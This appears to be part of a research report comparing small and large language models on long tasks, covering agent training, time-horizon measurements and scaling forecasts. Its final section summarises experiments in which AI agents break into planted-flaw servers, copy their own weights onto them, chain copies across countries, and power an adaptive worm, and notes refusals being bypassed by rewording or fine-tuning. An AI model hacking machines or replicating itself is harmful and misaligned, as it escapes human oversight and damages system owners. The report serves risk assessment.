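In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for 12 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The tasks include identifying a plant's species from its leaves and predicting which chatbot answer a user will prefer.

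After reinforcement learning, the small model scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 12 competitions, and Claude produced no valid entry on a ninth. The small model's advantage averaged 22% across all 12. Claude received no further training, but it had a harness that spent 24 hours searching for better solutions.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model separately for each competition, usually for one to three days on eight graphics processors, and then took the best of 128 programs it wrote for that competition. In effect, they used reinforcement learning to search for a good solution to one known problem at a time. They didn't test whether the trained model could solve a new one, so the results don't mean it had become a better machine-learning engineer. They had also chosen the 12 competitions because the untrained model could already produce valid entries for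 them.

The tasks also took few turns. The model wrote a complete program in a single response of at most 1,024 tokens, and sometimes revised an earlier one. It showed little ability to fix failed programs when the researchers gave it some to debug, which is a serious weakness for longer work.

Their experiment does show a problem that also affects longer tasks. Programs that ran quickly returned results sooner, so they influenced more updates. On one task, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and stopped trying slower, more accurate ones. Giving more weight to programs that took longer to run improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%. T1's training had a similar bias because its software cancelled the slowest attempts.

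### When partial credit helps

These researchers seem to disagree about whether to reward an agent for an incomplete solution. Pu and colleagues found partial credit unnecessary, while Wu and colleagues' smaller travel agents did best when training began with it. The T1 and Kaggle agent teams also considered it important. However, the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Model size | Success before reinforcement learning | Attempts per task in each update | Effect of partial credit |
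|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 14B | 22.8% | 32 | 1.8 points lower |
| Wu and colleagues, travel planning | 1.5B to 7B | 6.9% to 19.7% | 8 | 1.1 to 3.3 points higher with the best variant |
| Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, Kaggle | 3B | varies by competition | 128 | best solutions 22% better |
| Yang, Shi and colleagues, command line | 122B, 10B active | 43.8% or 49.4% | 1 | no matched comparison |

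The number of attempts per group can explain part of the disagreement between Pu's and Wu's teams. Wu and colleagues' smallest model had at most a 44% chance of producing an informative group with eight attempts, but the chance could have been as high as 90% with 32. Partial credit adds less when most groups already provide a signal.

But the effects are small. Pu and colleagues estimate that random variation in the test alone gives their scores a standard error of about 0.5 points, and they call the 1.8-point difference suggestive. They tried partial credit only with groups of 32 attempts. Repeating the comparison with groups of eight would show whether partial credit makes up for fewer attempts.

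T1 is limited evidence for partial credit because, as Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not isolate the effect of the reward. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward raised the untrained model's score from 43.8% to only 47.2%, less than supervised fine-tuning achieved. But that run also used different training tasks, started from a model without fine-tuning, and lacked the method for reusing the router's choices. Its critic had no prior training, and in 30 of the 58 logged steps the critic's predictions added noise to the updates instead of removing it.

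They also tried GRPO with partial credit. The model solved 46 of the 89 tasks after ten updates and the same number after 20. Partial credit alone did not keep the model improving, although 20 updates is a short trial.

The Kaggle experiment provides the clearest case for rewarding partial progress. Many of the 3-billion-parameter model's early programs crashed before producing anything that could be scored. A reward of 0.1 for each completed stage, such as loading the data or training a predictive model, meant that a program that nearly worked earned more than one that failed at once. Without these rewards, some training runs never produced a valid entry, even with 128 attempts per update.

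Partial credit thus seems most useful when a model almost never succeeds, or when each attempt takes too much compute to run large groups. Both conditions are more likely with small models and long tasks. Partial credit can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In Tencent's experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, rewarding the number of checks passed led to longer and longer attempts, because an agent that kept working could pass a few more.

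### Small models as helpers

A small model can be useful in a long task without managing all of it. Coding agents increasingly hand narrow jobs, such as running a program's tests, to a subagent with its own context. The subagent reads through thousands of lines of output and returns only what the main agent needs, which keeps the main agent's context short. Developers typically use a large model for both roles.

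In *Terminus-4B* (2026), Garg, Nitin and Huang replaced a large subagent with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. They report that it was comparable to leading models at running commands and reduced token use by up to 30% without lowering benchmark scores. The main agent still has to plan the work, remember the goal and notice when something has gone wrong. The result supports using small models for parts of long tasks, but it is not evidence that a model of that size could finish one alone.

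### Untrained rivals and familiar harnesses

As in the travel experiment, most headline comparisons here are between a small model trained for the task and a large model that has only been prompted. On AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 83.9% of Test-Normal with a plain harness and no special training, about the same as Pu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model. A small model trained for one set of apps can therefore match a strong general model on those apps, although Claude reached 89.3% with extra software that selects written instructions for each task.

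The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. T1 beat GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 64.0% to 54.8% in the harness T1 had trained in, but GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in OpenAI's own harness. Yang, Shi and colleagues point out that their model's rivals had not trained for the test harness. They give the test's turn limit as 60 in one place and 500 in another.

Published results are partly selected for success. The Kaggle researchers picked competitions that their model could enter. The T1 team measured scores every ten updates, and 64.0% was the highest. The paper highlights T1's perfect score on debugging, which comes from five tasks. Pu and colleagues reported one complete training run per setting, so it is unclear how often another team would reach the same score.

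Each system also worked in a narrow field with an automatic check for success. Pu and colleagues limit their claims to agents that write code or use a shell, work for tens of turns and face a reliable test at the end. They trained a different model for software repair, so they did not show that one small model could do both jobs. Chen and colleagues note that AppWorld has no scams, ambiguous requests or random failures, all of which an agent with access to someone's real accounts would meet.

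These projects report success rates on fixed sets of tasks but not how long the tasks take people, so an agent that completes 83% of AppWorld's requests might have a time horizon of minutes or hours.

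## Time horizons of published models compared with their size

METR has measured the time horizons of a few models whose parameter counts are public. These models differ in age, developer and training as well as size, so they allow only rough comparisons.

### The open-weight models with a measured horizon

In June 2025, METR published results for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It later added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-2's parameters are also public. All the values below come from METR's older set of 170 tasks.

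| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | 50% horizon (interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5B | 1.5B | 2 s (0.1 to 8 s) | under 1 s |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 72B | 72B | 2.2 min (0.7 to 4.7) | 25 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72B | 72B | 5.2 min (2.2 to 10.8) | 56 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B | 18 min (9 to 35) | 3.9 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B | 37B | 27 min (14 to 51) | 4.3 min |
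| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Mar 2025 | 671B | 37B | 23 min (11 to 42) | 5.3 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 671B | 37B | 31 min (13 to 64) | 3.8 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117B | 5B | 45 min | 7 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 1,000B | 32B | 58 min | 12 min |

Most of the intervals run from about half the estimate to about twice it, and the last two estimates deserve the same caution.

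GPT-2, from 2019, is the only small model in the table. METR has published no horizon for any newer open-weight model with 32 billion parameters or fewer. As of September 2026, the last open-weight model of any size in METR's update log was Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

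The older values for open-weight models in this table also cannot be compared directly with newer values for frontier models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, but none of those in this table. The change lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

METR may also have underestimated some of these models. It spent roughly one working day per model getting the best performance out of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some others. It thought Qwen2.5-72B might have benefited from a larger token budget, but could not provide one because the service running the model was unreliable. METR relies on outside companies to run open-weight models, and a faulty set-up at one of them can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

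### Models of the same size from different dates

Qwen2.5-72B came out 15 weeks after Qwen2-72B and has the same number of parameters, but its horizon is 2.3 times as long. The intervals for the two horizons overlap, but much of the uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones, so the difference is more reliable than the overlap suggests. The gain must have come from changes other than size, mainly in training.

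DeepSeek's four models also share one size. The company made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, mostly on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1 and 31 for the updated R1. Its estimate of the 80% horizon was 3.9 minutes for V3 and 3.8 for the updated R1, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a real change. On these figures, better training helped the model finish some longer tasks without making it more reliable on short ones.

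Parameter count alone is a weak guide to a model's time horizon. gpt-oss-120b had a longer estimated horizon than the updated R1, which has almost six times as many total parameters and came out ten weeks earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking has more than eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but its horizon was only 29% longer. These models come from different companies, so the 29% difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra parameters.

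Benchmarks of mostly shorter tasks show similar results. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 and the original Kimi K2 scores 140.4. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Kimi K2 Thinking also shows that a high turn count does not imply a long time horizon. Moonshot AI claims that the model can use tools steadily for 200 to 300 calls in a row (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*), but METR estimates its time horizon at just under an hour of human work.

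Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its horizon roughly matched that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. Even with a trillion parameters, it was well behind the leading companies' models by this measure. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the same set of tasks, three times that of gpt-oss-120b, which was released two days before it.

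### Why time horizons might grow in proportion to compute

With so few open-weight models to compare, another approach is to study how horizons change with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a simple economic model of this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to study what would happen to METR's trend if companies had to increase their compute more slowly.

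They start by assuming that better algorithms work like extra compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the training compute, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F can be almost any smooth function.

They then assume that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute of their own, E:

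dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

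If companies also split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then C and E grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the horizon becomes

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. In principle, γ could change as models improve. But horizons and compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could only happen in this model if γ stayed constant. It follows that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons.

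The conclusion depends heavily on compute being the limit on research. If AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress by doing the work of researchers, horizons could grow quickly even if compute did not, but Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude that possibility. Adding human researchers makes little difference, as they estimate that halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

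The assumption of steady growth is also debatable. On METR's older tasks, horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 109 days from 2024 onwards. If growth in compute did not speed up to match, something else was lengthening horizons, and an obvious candidate is the rise of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

### The evidence and the seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that, if γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales will be a straight line for models that use the same algorithms, with the same slope for every family. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

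A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results. This rose to 95% after an adjustment for models trained on more or less text than is ideal for their size. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times the compute.

This is far less than the ninetyfold increase that Fogelson and colleagues estimated was needed to double the number of error-free steps. However, the two quantities are different. The Llama and Qwen2.5 models also had short horizons, which Fithian found easier to lengthen than long ones.

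Not all of the 30 data points are direct measurements. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons of the Qwen2.5 models from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models, including one with 8 billion parameters, on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. These runs partly make up for the absence of small models from METR's own list.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes how to make this inference when only an overall score is available. The researcher assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in METR's own tests (a β of about 0.6 in METR's curve), then finds the horizon that would produce the model's actual score. METR warns that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, which is a particular problem for weak models on hard tests.

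The line also levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, as reported in the press, which imply slower growth from about 2028. If the 2019 to 2025 trend continued, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because models reach that level later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

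If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with a 50% horizon of one week arriving seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues present the forecast mainly as an illustration, and progress has already been faster than the trend it starts from. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would have grown to 16 hours around November 2026, but METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

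### Why compute is not size

A model's training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A 70-billion-parameter model would use the same amount after 1.7 trillion tokens, but it would need almost nine times as much memory as the 8-billion-parameter model.

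For a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but training it takes roughly as much compute as training a dense model with 37 billion parameters on the same text. Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation because generating rollouts also takes compute, and a small model can generate very many.

A forecast about compute therefore cannot be converted directly into a forecast about size. The Llama 3.1 family comes closest to allowing this, because Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so compute rose in proportion to parameters. Under Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would have a horizon about 2.8 times as long. If the amount of text also grew tenfold, compute would rise a hundredfold and the horizon about eightfold.

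The first of these figures is roughly twice the 1.45-fold gain that Guo and colleagues' puzzle results imply for ten times the parameters. METR's tasks require knowledge as well as accurate steps, which may be why size helps more on them. But each estimate comes from a handful of models, so the difference could be due to chance.

### How fast smaller models catch up

Models of a given size keep getting better. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts a score from a model's size. They define any other model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and its density as its effective size divided by its real size. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches the score predicted for an 8-billion-parameter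 reference model has a density of 2.

"Densing Law of LLMs" calculated the density of 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming problems. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched or beat Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral's release, with roughly a third of the parameters. Small models made by compressing larger ones usually had lower density than the originals.

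The largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the curve is an extrapolation for most of the models it describes. Xiao and colleagues also note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months, citing a later account of the law.

Suppose that the number of parameters needed for a fixed score is 1 trillion today and halves every 3.5 months. After five halvings, or 17.5 months, the required size would be about 31 billion. The fifth halving would bring the model within this report's definition of small.

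The rate of one halving every 3.5 months may be too optimistic. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. A tenfold reduction is 3.3 halvings, which should take less than a year at that rate. If it took about three years, each halving lasted nearly 11 months, and going from 1 trillion parameters to 31 billion would take about four and a half years. A 7-billion-parameter model may have reached that level before 2026, so the slower rate is only a cautious alternative.

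If the faster rate also applies to METR's results, a model with about 29 billion parameters should have matched gpt-oss-120b's 45-minute horizon by about March 2026, and one with 31 billion should match Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes by April 2027. Several models of about the right size came out in 2026, but nobody has published a METR result that tests the first prediction.

Open-weight models are not necessarily small, so the gap between them and closed models doesn't measure how far small models trail large ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If an open-weight model catches up by growing larger, that isn't evidence that a small model could catch up too.

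### Why scores on short tests may not carry over

The density figures come from tests that a model answers in a single response. By the step-horizon formula, models with nearly equal scores on such tests can have very different step horizons, so a small model that has caught up on short questions may still be well behind on long tasks.

Larger models tend to know more facts, which is another reason for doubt. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, ranging from well known to very obscure. One question is about a little-known computer scientist's field and a piece of that person's work. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters.

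Newer models were hardly more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He argues that better training can compress skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not arbitrary facts, because each fact takes up storage. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a 31-billion-parameter model can hold about 8 to 16 gigabytes of facts, and a trillion-parameter model about 250 to 500 gigabytes.

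An agent can look up some of the facts its model lacks, and Chen and colleagues' AppWorld agent learned to consult the documentation more often. But each search adds turns and fills the context, and the agent has to recognise that it needs to search. A programmer who remembers that a certain library mishandles time zones may find a bug in minutes, while one who has never heard of this may not know what to look for. Li did not test agents, so it is still unknown how much missing knowledge shortens the tasks they can complete.

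Public benchmarks can also exaggerate how far open-weight models have caught up. The WeirdML team, which runs a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The best open models were about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions or tuned their models to do well on that kind of test. Faults at the companies that run open models for private testing could also account for some of the difference.

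### Time horizons from WeirdML

WeirdML provides a second set of time horizons. In each of its 17 tasks, a model writes a program that has to learn from an unfamiliar dataset within two minutes on one graphics card. One dataset contains scattered points, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the program must identify the shape. The model gets five attempts and receives its result after each.

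The benchmark's creator could not afford to time people on these tasks. Instead, he asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of several scores. He used these estimates to fit curves like METR's to ten models, each of which was the best on the benchmark when it came out. The 50% horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

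The estimated human times are a serious weakness. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator made his own estimates for three tasks before looking at the models', and his were a third as long for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Adjusting all the times to match his estimates brought the horizons close to METR's, which he thinks is probably a coincidence, and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon.

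The tasks also involve at most five rounds of feedback, so a horizon of 38 hours is little evidence of whether an agent can keep working through hundreds of turns. The published curve cannot show the effect of size, because the ten models were the best of their time and most were closed. But WeirdML also has results for open-weight models. Calculating their horizons in the same way would be an easy first comparison across sizes, since any error in the human times would affect all the models.

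### Parameters for a one-hour or one-day task

The smallest recent model with a METR horizon close to one hour is gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion total parameters. Its estimated horizon is 45 minutes, and an hour is well within the usual margin of error. As of August 2025, roughly 120 billion parameters were therefore enough for about an even chance of success at tasks of 45 minutes to an hour, though this doesn't show that a model needs that many. At an 80% chance of success, the horizon is only seven minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 12 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking.

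A rough calculation can extend this to a small model. Guo and colleagues' exponent of 0.16 gives a low estimate of how much size matters, and Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454 gives a high one. By these estimates, if a model with 117 billion parameters had a 45-minute horizon in August 2025, one with 31 billion would have had a horizon of between 25 and 36 minutes. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which by their exponent would make horizons about 1.8 times as long. The small model's horizon would then have been between 43 and 64 minutes by August 2026.

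The calculation makes a one-hour horizon for a small model plausible by now, but it is too uncertain to establish it. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. The calculation also does not account for gpt-oss-120b using only 5 billion parameters per token, while a dense 31-billion-parameter model would use all 31 billion.

Published measurements don't show how many parameters a model needs for a task that takes a person a full eight-hour working day. The longest horizon METR has published for an open-weight model is under an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have 50% horizons beyond eight hours, but Anthropic does not disclose their size. At 80% reliability, even Mythos Preview's horizon is only about three hours.

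Running small models through METR's current tasks would answer much of this. The tasks have become too easy to measure the best models precisely, but they are well suited to horizons of a few minutes to a few hours. A useful experiment would test one developer's models at about 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus one of 100 billion or more. Each would need the same harness and a token budget large enough that more tokens no longer help. Testing the same sizes from the developer's next generation would separate the effect of size from that of better training.

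Published models may fall short of what their size allows, because few developers train small models thoroughly for long tasks. The experiment should also train models of each size with reinforcement learning on separate long tasks, using settings tuned for that size, and measure their horizons before and after. If the small models' horizons stopped growing while the larger models' kept growing, that would be good evidence that size limits the horizon.

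## Hacking, self-replication and unrequested actions by small open models

An agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would be hard to stop, because someone would have to find and shut down every copy. Self-replication also takes many steps that depend on one another. The agent has to gain access to another machine, move tens of gigabytes of parameters onto it, install the software that runs them and check that the copy works. Small open-weight models have two advantages here over the best closed ones. The agent doesn't have to steal their parameters from a company, and the copy can run on a single graphics processor.

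### The parts of replication that were hard in 2025

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's parameters, running the model on new machines, and keeping it running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance on each to have an even chance over ten. The models had most trouble passing the identity checks that some providers require and setting up copies that would last. The benchmark scored each part separately, so it doesn't measure how often a model would complete all four in one run.

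Researchers at Fudan University state in *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* that more than ten models copied themselves, some with only 14 billion parameters. Their 2025 paper reports a 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B, but the agent started with direct access to the target machine.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, rates the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The results are easier to reconcile than these ratings suggest, because the Fudan team mainly tested whether models could copy themselves, while RepliBench also covered other obstacles to replication. Neither study showed an agent replicating repeatedly without help while finding its own resources and avoiding detection.

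The Fudan experiment also did not include breaking into a computer. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat breaking into systems without human help as a core skill behind harmful autonomous cyberattacks. An agent with this skill can avoid the identity checks by taking over computers instead of renting them.

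### Palisade's test of hacking and copying together

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first experiment to combine hacking and self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single prompt to break into a web server and copy onto it the model, the harness and the software needed to run them. The researchers had deliberately built one flaw into the server. A run counted as a success if the copy on the server answered requests.

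The open-weight models worked as a pair of agents. The first broke in and then started a second, which did the copying with a fresh context. A single agent doing the whole job tended to run out of context. The table shows how many runs reached each stage on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
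| Total parameters | 27B | 35B | 122B |
| Active parameters | 27B | 3B | 10B |
| Graphics processors | one A100 | one A100 | two H100s |
| Runs without a refusal | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Took full control of the server | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Started the second agent | 27 | 10 | 15 |
| Produced a working copy | 16 (33%) | 4 (13%) | 9 (19%) |

The test was slightly different for closed models. They have no access to their own parameters, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A single agent did the whole job, in a harness that Palisade wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs (33%) and Claude Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36 (81%).

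Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies by launching attacks on new targets from servers that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had set up. The model succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second stage and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third, which is why the paper gives its success rate as 6% to 19%. The targets at each stage had a different security flaw, so the lower rates don't show that the copies were less capable than the original.

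In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each copy attacking the next machine. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This single chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. If each attempt had the same 33% chance of success that the model had on the first target, about one chain in 27 would get that far.

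### Why the smaller model did better

The 27-billion-parameter model outperformed one with more than four times as many parameters, 33% to 19%. But the samples are small, and if the two models were equally good at the task, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

The order isn't reversed if size means active parameters. The three models in the table, with 3, 10 and 27 billion active parameters, succeeded in 13%, 19% and 33% of runs, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

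Almost the whole gap between the two models comes from the handover between the agents. The 27-billion-parameter model started the second agent in 27 of the 28 runs in which it had control of the server, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in only 15 of 30. The larger model took control slightly more often, in 64% of runs compared with 58%. Once the second agent had started, it succeeded in 60% of cases for the larger model and 59% for the smaller.

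Not delegating is a real failure on a long task, but it isn't a lack of hacking skill, and a slightly different harness might have prevented it. The larger model ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and the smaller in Qwen Code CLI, which Alibaba built for its own models. But the harness can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used the same harness as the 27-billion-parameter model and started a second agent in only 10 of 25 cases.

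Training also differed, since the smaller model belongs to a newer generation. One pair of models in the study shows the effect of newer training more clearly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have the same total and active parameter counts, used the same harness and attacked the same server. The older model took control in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. The newer one took control in 25 of 31 runs, more than double the older model's rate, and produced four working copies. The difference in working copies could be chance, but the difference in break-ins is too large for that.

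Each open-weight model had to copy itself, which was easier for a smaller model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to move about 119 gigabytes and needed a target with enough graphics memory to run it. The researchers list transfers that ran out of time among the usual causes of failure after the second agent started. The smaller model's advantage in copying doesn't explain the result on the first target, where the larger model mostly failed earlier, but it would matter outside a laboratory because a small model can run on many more machines.

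The result is therefore good evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model can complete this task, but it does little to show that extra parameters don't help. The tie with GPT-5.4 also calls for caution, because the two models had different harnesses and moved different files.

### Where the runs failed

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B failed in 32 of its 48 runs, and 31 of those failures happened at two of the eight recorded milestones: obtaining a password for the server (20 runs) and getting the copied model to start (11). It succeeded almost every time at the others. These results don't fit the simplest theory of long tasks, in which every step has the same chance of failure. Improving the model at those two milestones would raise its success rate far more than making it a little more accurate at every step.

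Anthropic's models improved in a similar way. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server in all 36 runs but produced two working copies. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 runs and produced six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29. The gains came entirely from the second half of the task, setting up a large model on an unfamiliar machine. OpenAI's models went from no working copies with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 12 with GPT-5.4.

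Air and colleagues attribute most late failures of otherwise willing agents to full contexts and slow transfers "rather than capability limits". But filling the context is arguably a capability limit, because long tasks require an agent to keep track of its work without running out of context.

### Planted flaws and explicit instructions

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said they were less worried about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. Palisade's experiment is more relevant to the criminal use of agents, because it tested whether models could replicate when instructed to, not whether they would choose to.

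The task was also much easier than a real attack. Air and colleagues acknowledge that:

- each server had a single flaw of low difficulty and no defences, such as a firewall for web traffic or software that detects intruders;
- each application stored a password that gave access to the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do;
- the prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine;
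- every target had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which only a small share of machines on the internet have.

They think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which their experiment didn't test.

The researchers argue that their results should be taken seriously partly because they did little to help the models. They used general-purpose harnesses, fine-tuned nothing and didn't adapt their prompts to any particular open-weight model. They also argue that because hacking ability is improving independently, the weakness of the targets matters less than the demonstration that a model can copy itself after a break-in. An A100 rents for only one to two dollars an hour. They say Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for consumer hardware, but they ran it only on a data-centre processor, and compressing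 it for a gaming card might lower its success rate.

Refusals offered some protection but were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 requests on the first target, none of 114 on the second and 327 of 421 on the third. On the first target, counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%, GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.6-27B's from 33% to 27%. Rewording a request often got around a refusal. An attacker can also fine-tune an open-weight model to stop it refusing, so the rates that exclude refusals better indicate what a determined person could do.

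Palisade's results settle part of the disagreement between RepliBench and the Fudan study. Small open-weight models can now break into a weak server and copy themselves in one continuous run, at least some of the time, which nobody had shown in 2025. These experiments did not test whether an agent can last for long when people are trying to remove it.

### A worm that runs on one graphics processor

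A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a different attack for each machine. They kept it inside an isolated network and left many details of its construction out of the paper.

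The network had 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one planted flaw of a kind common in company networks. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share controlled as 73.8% because it divides by the number of identified flaws instead of the number of machines.

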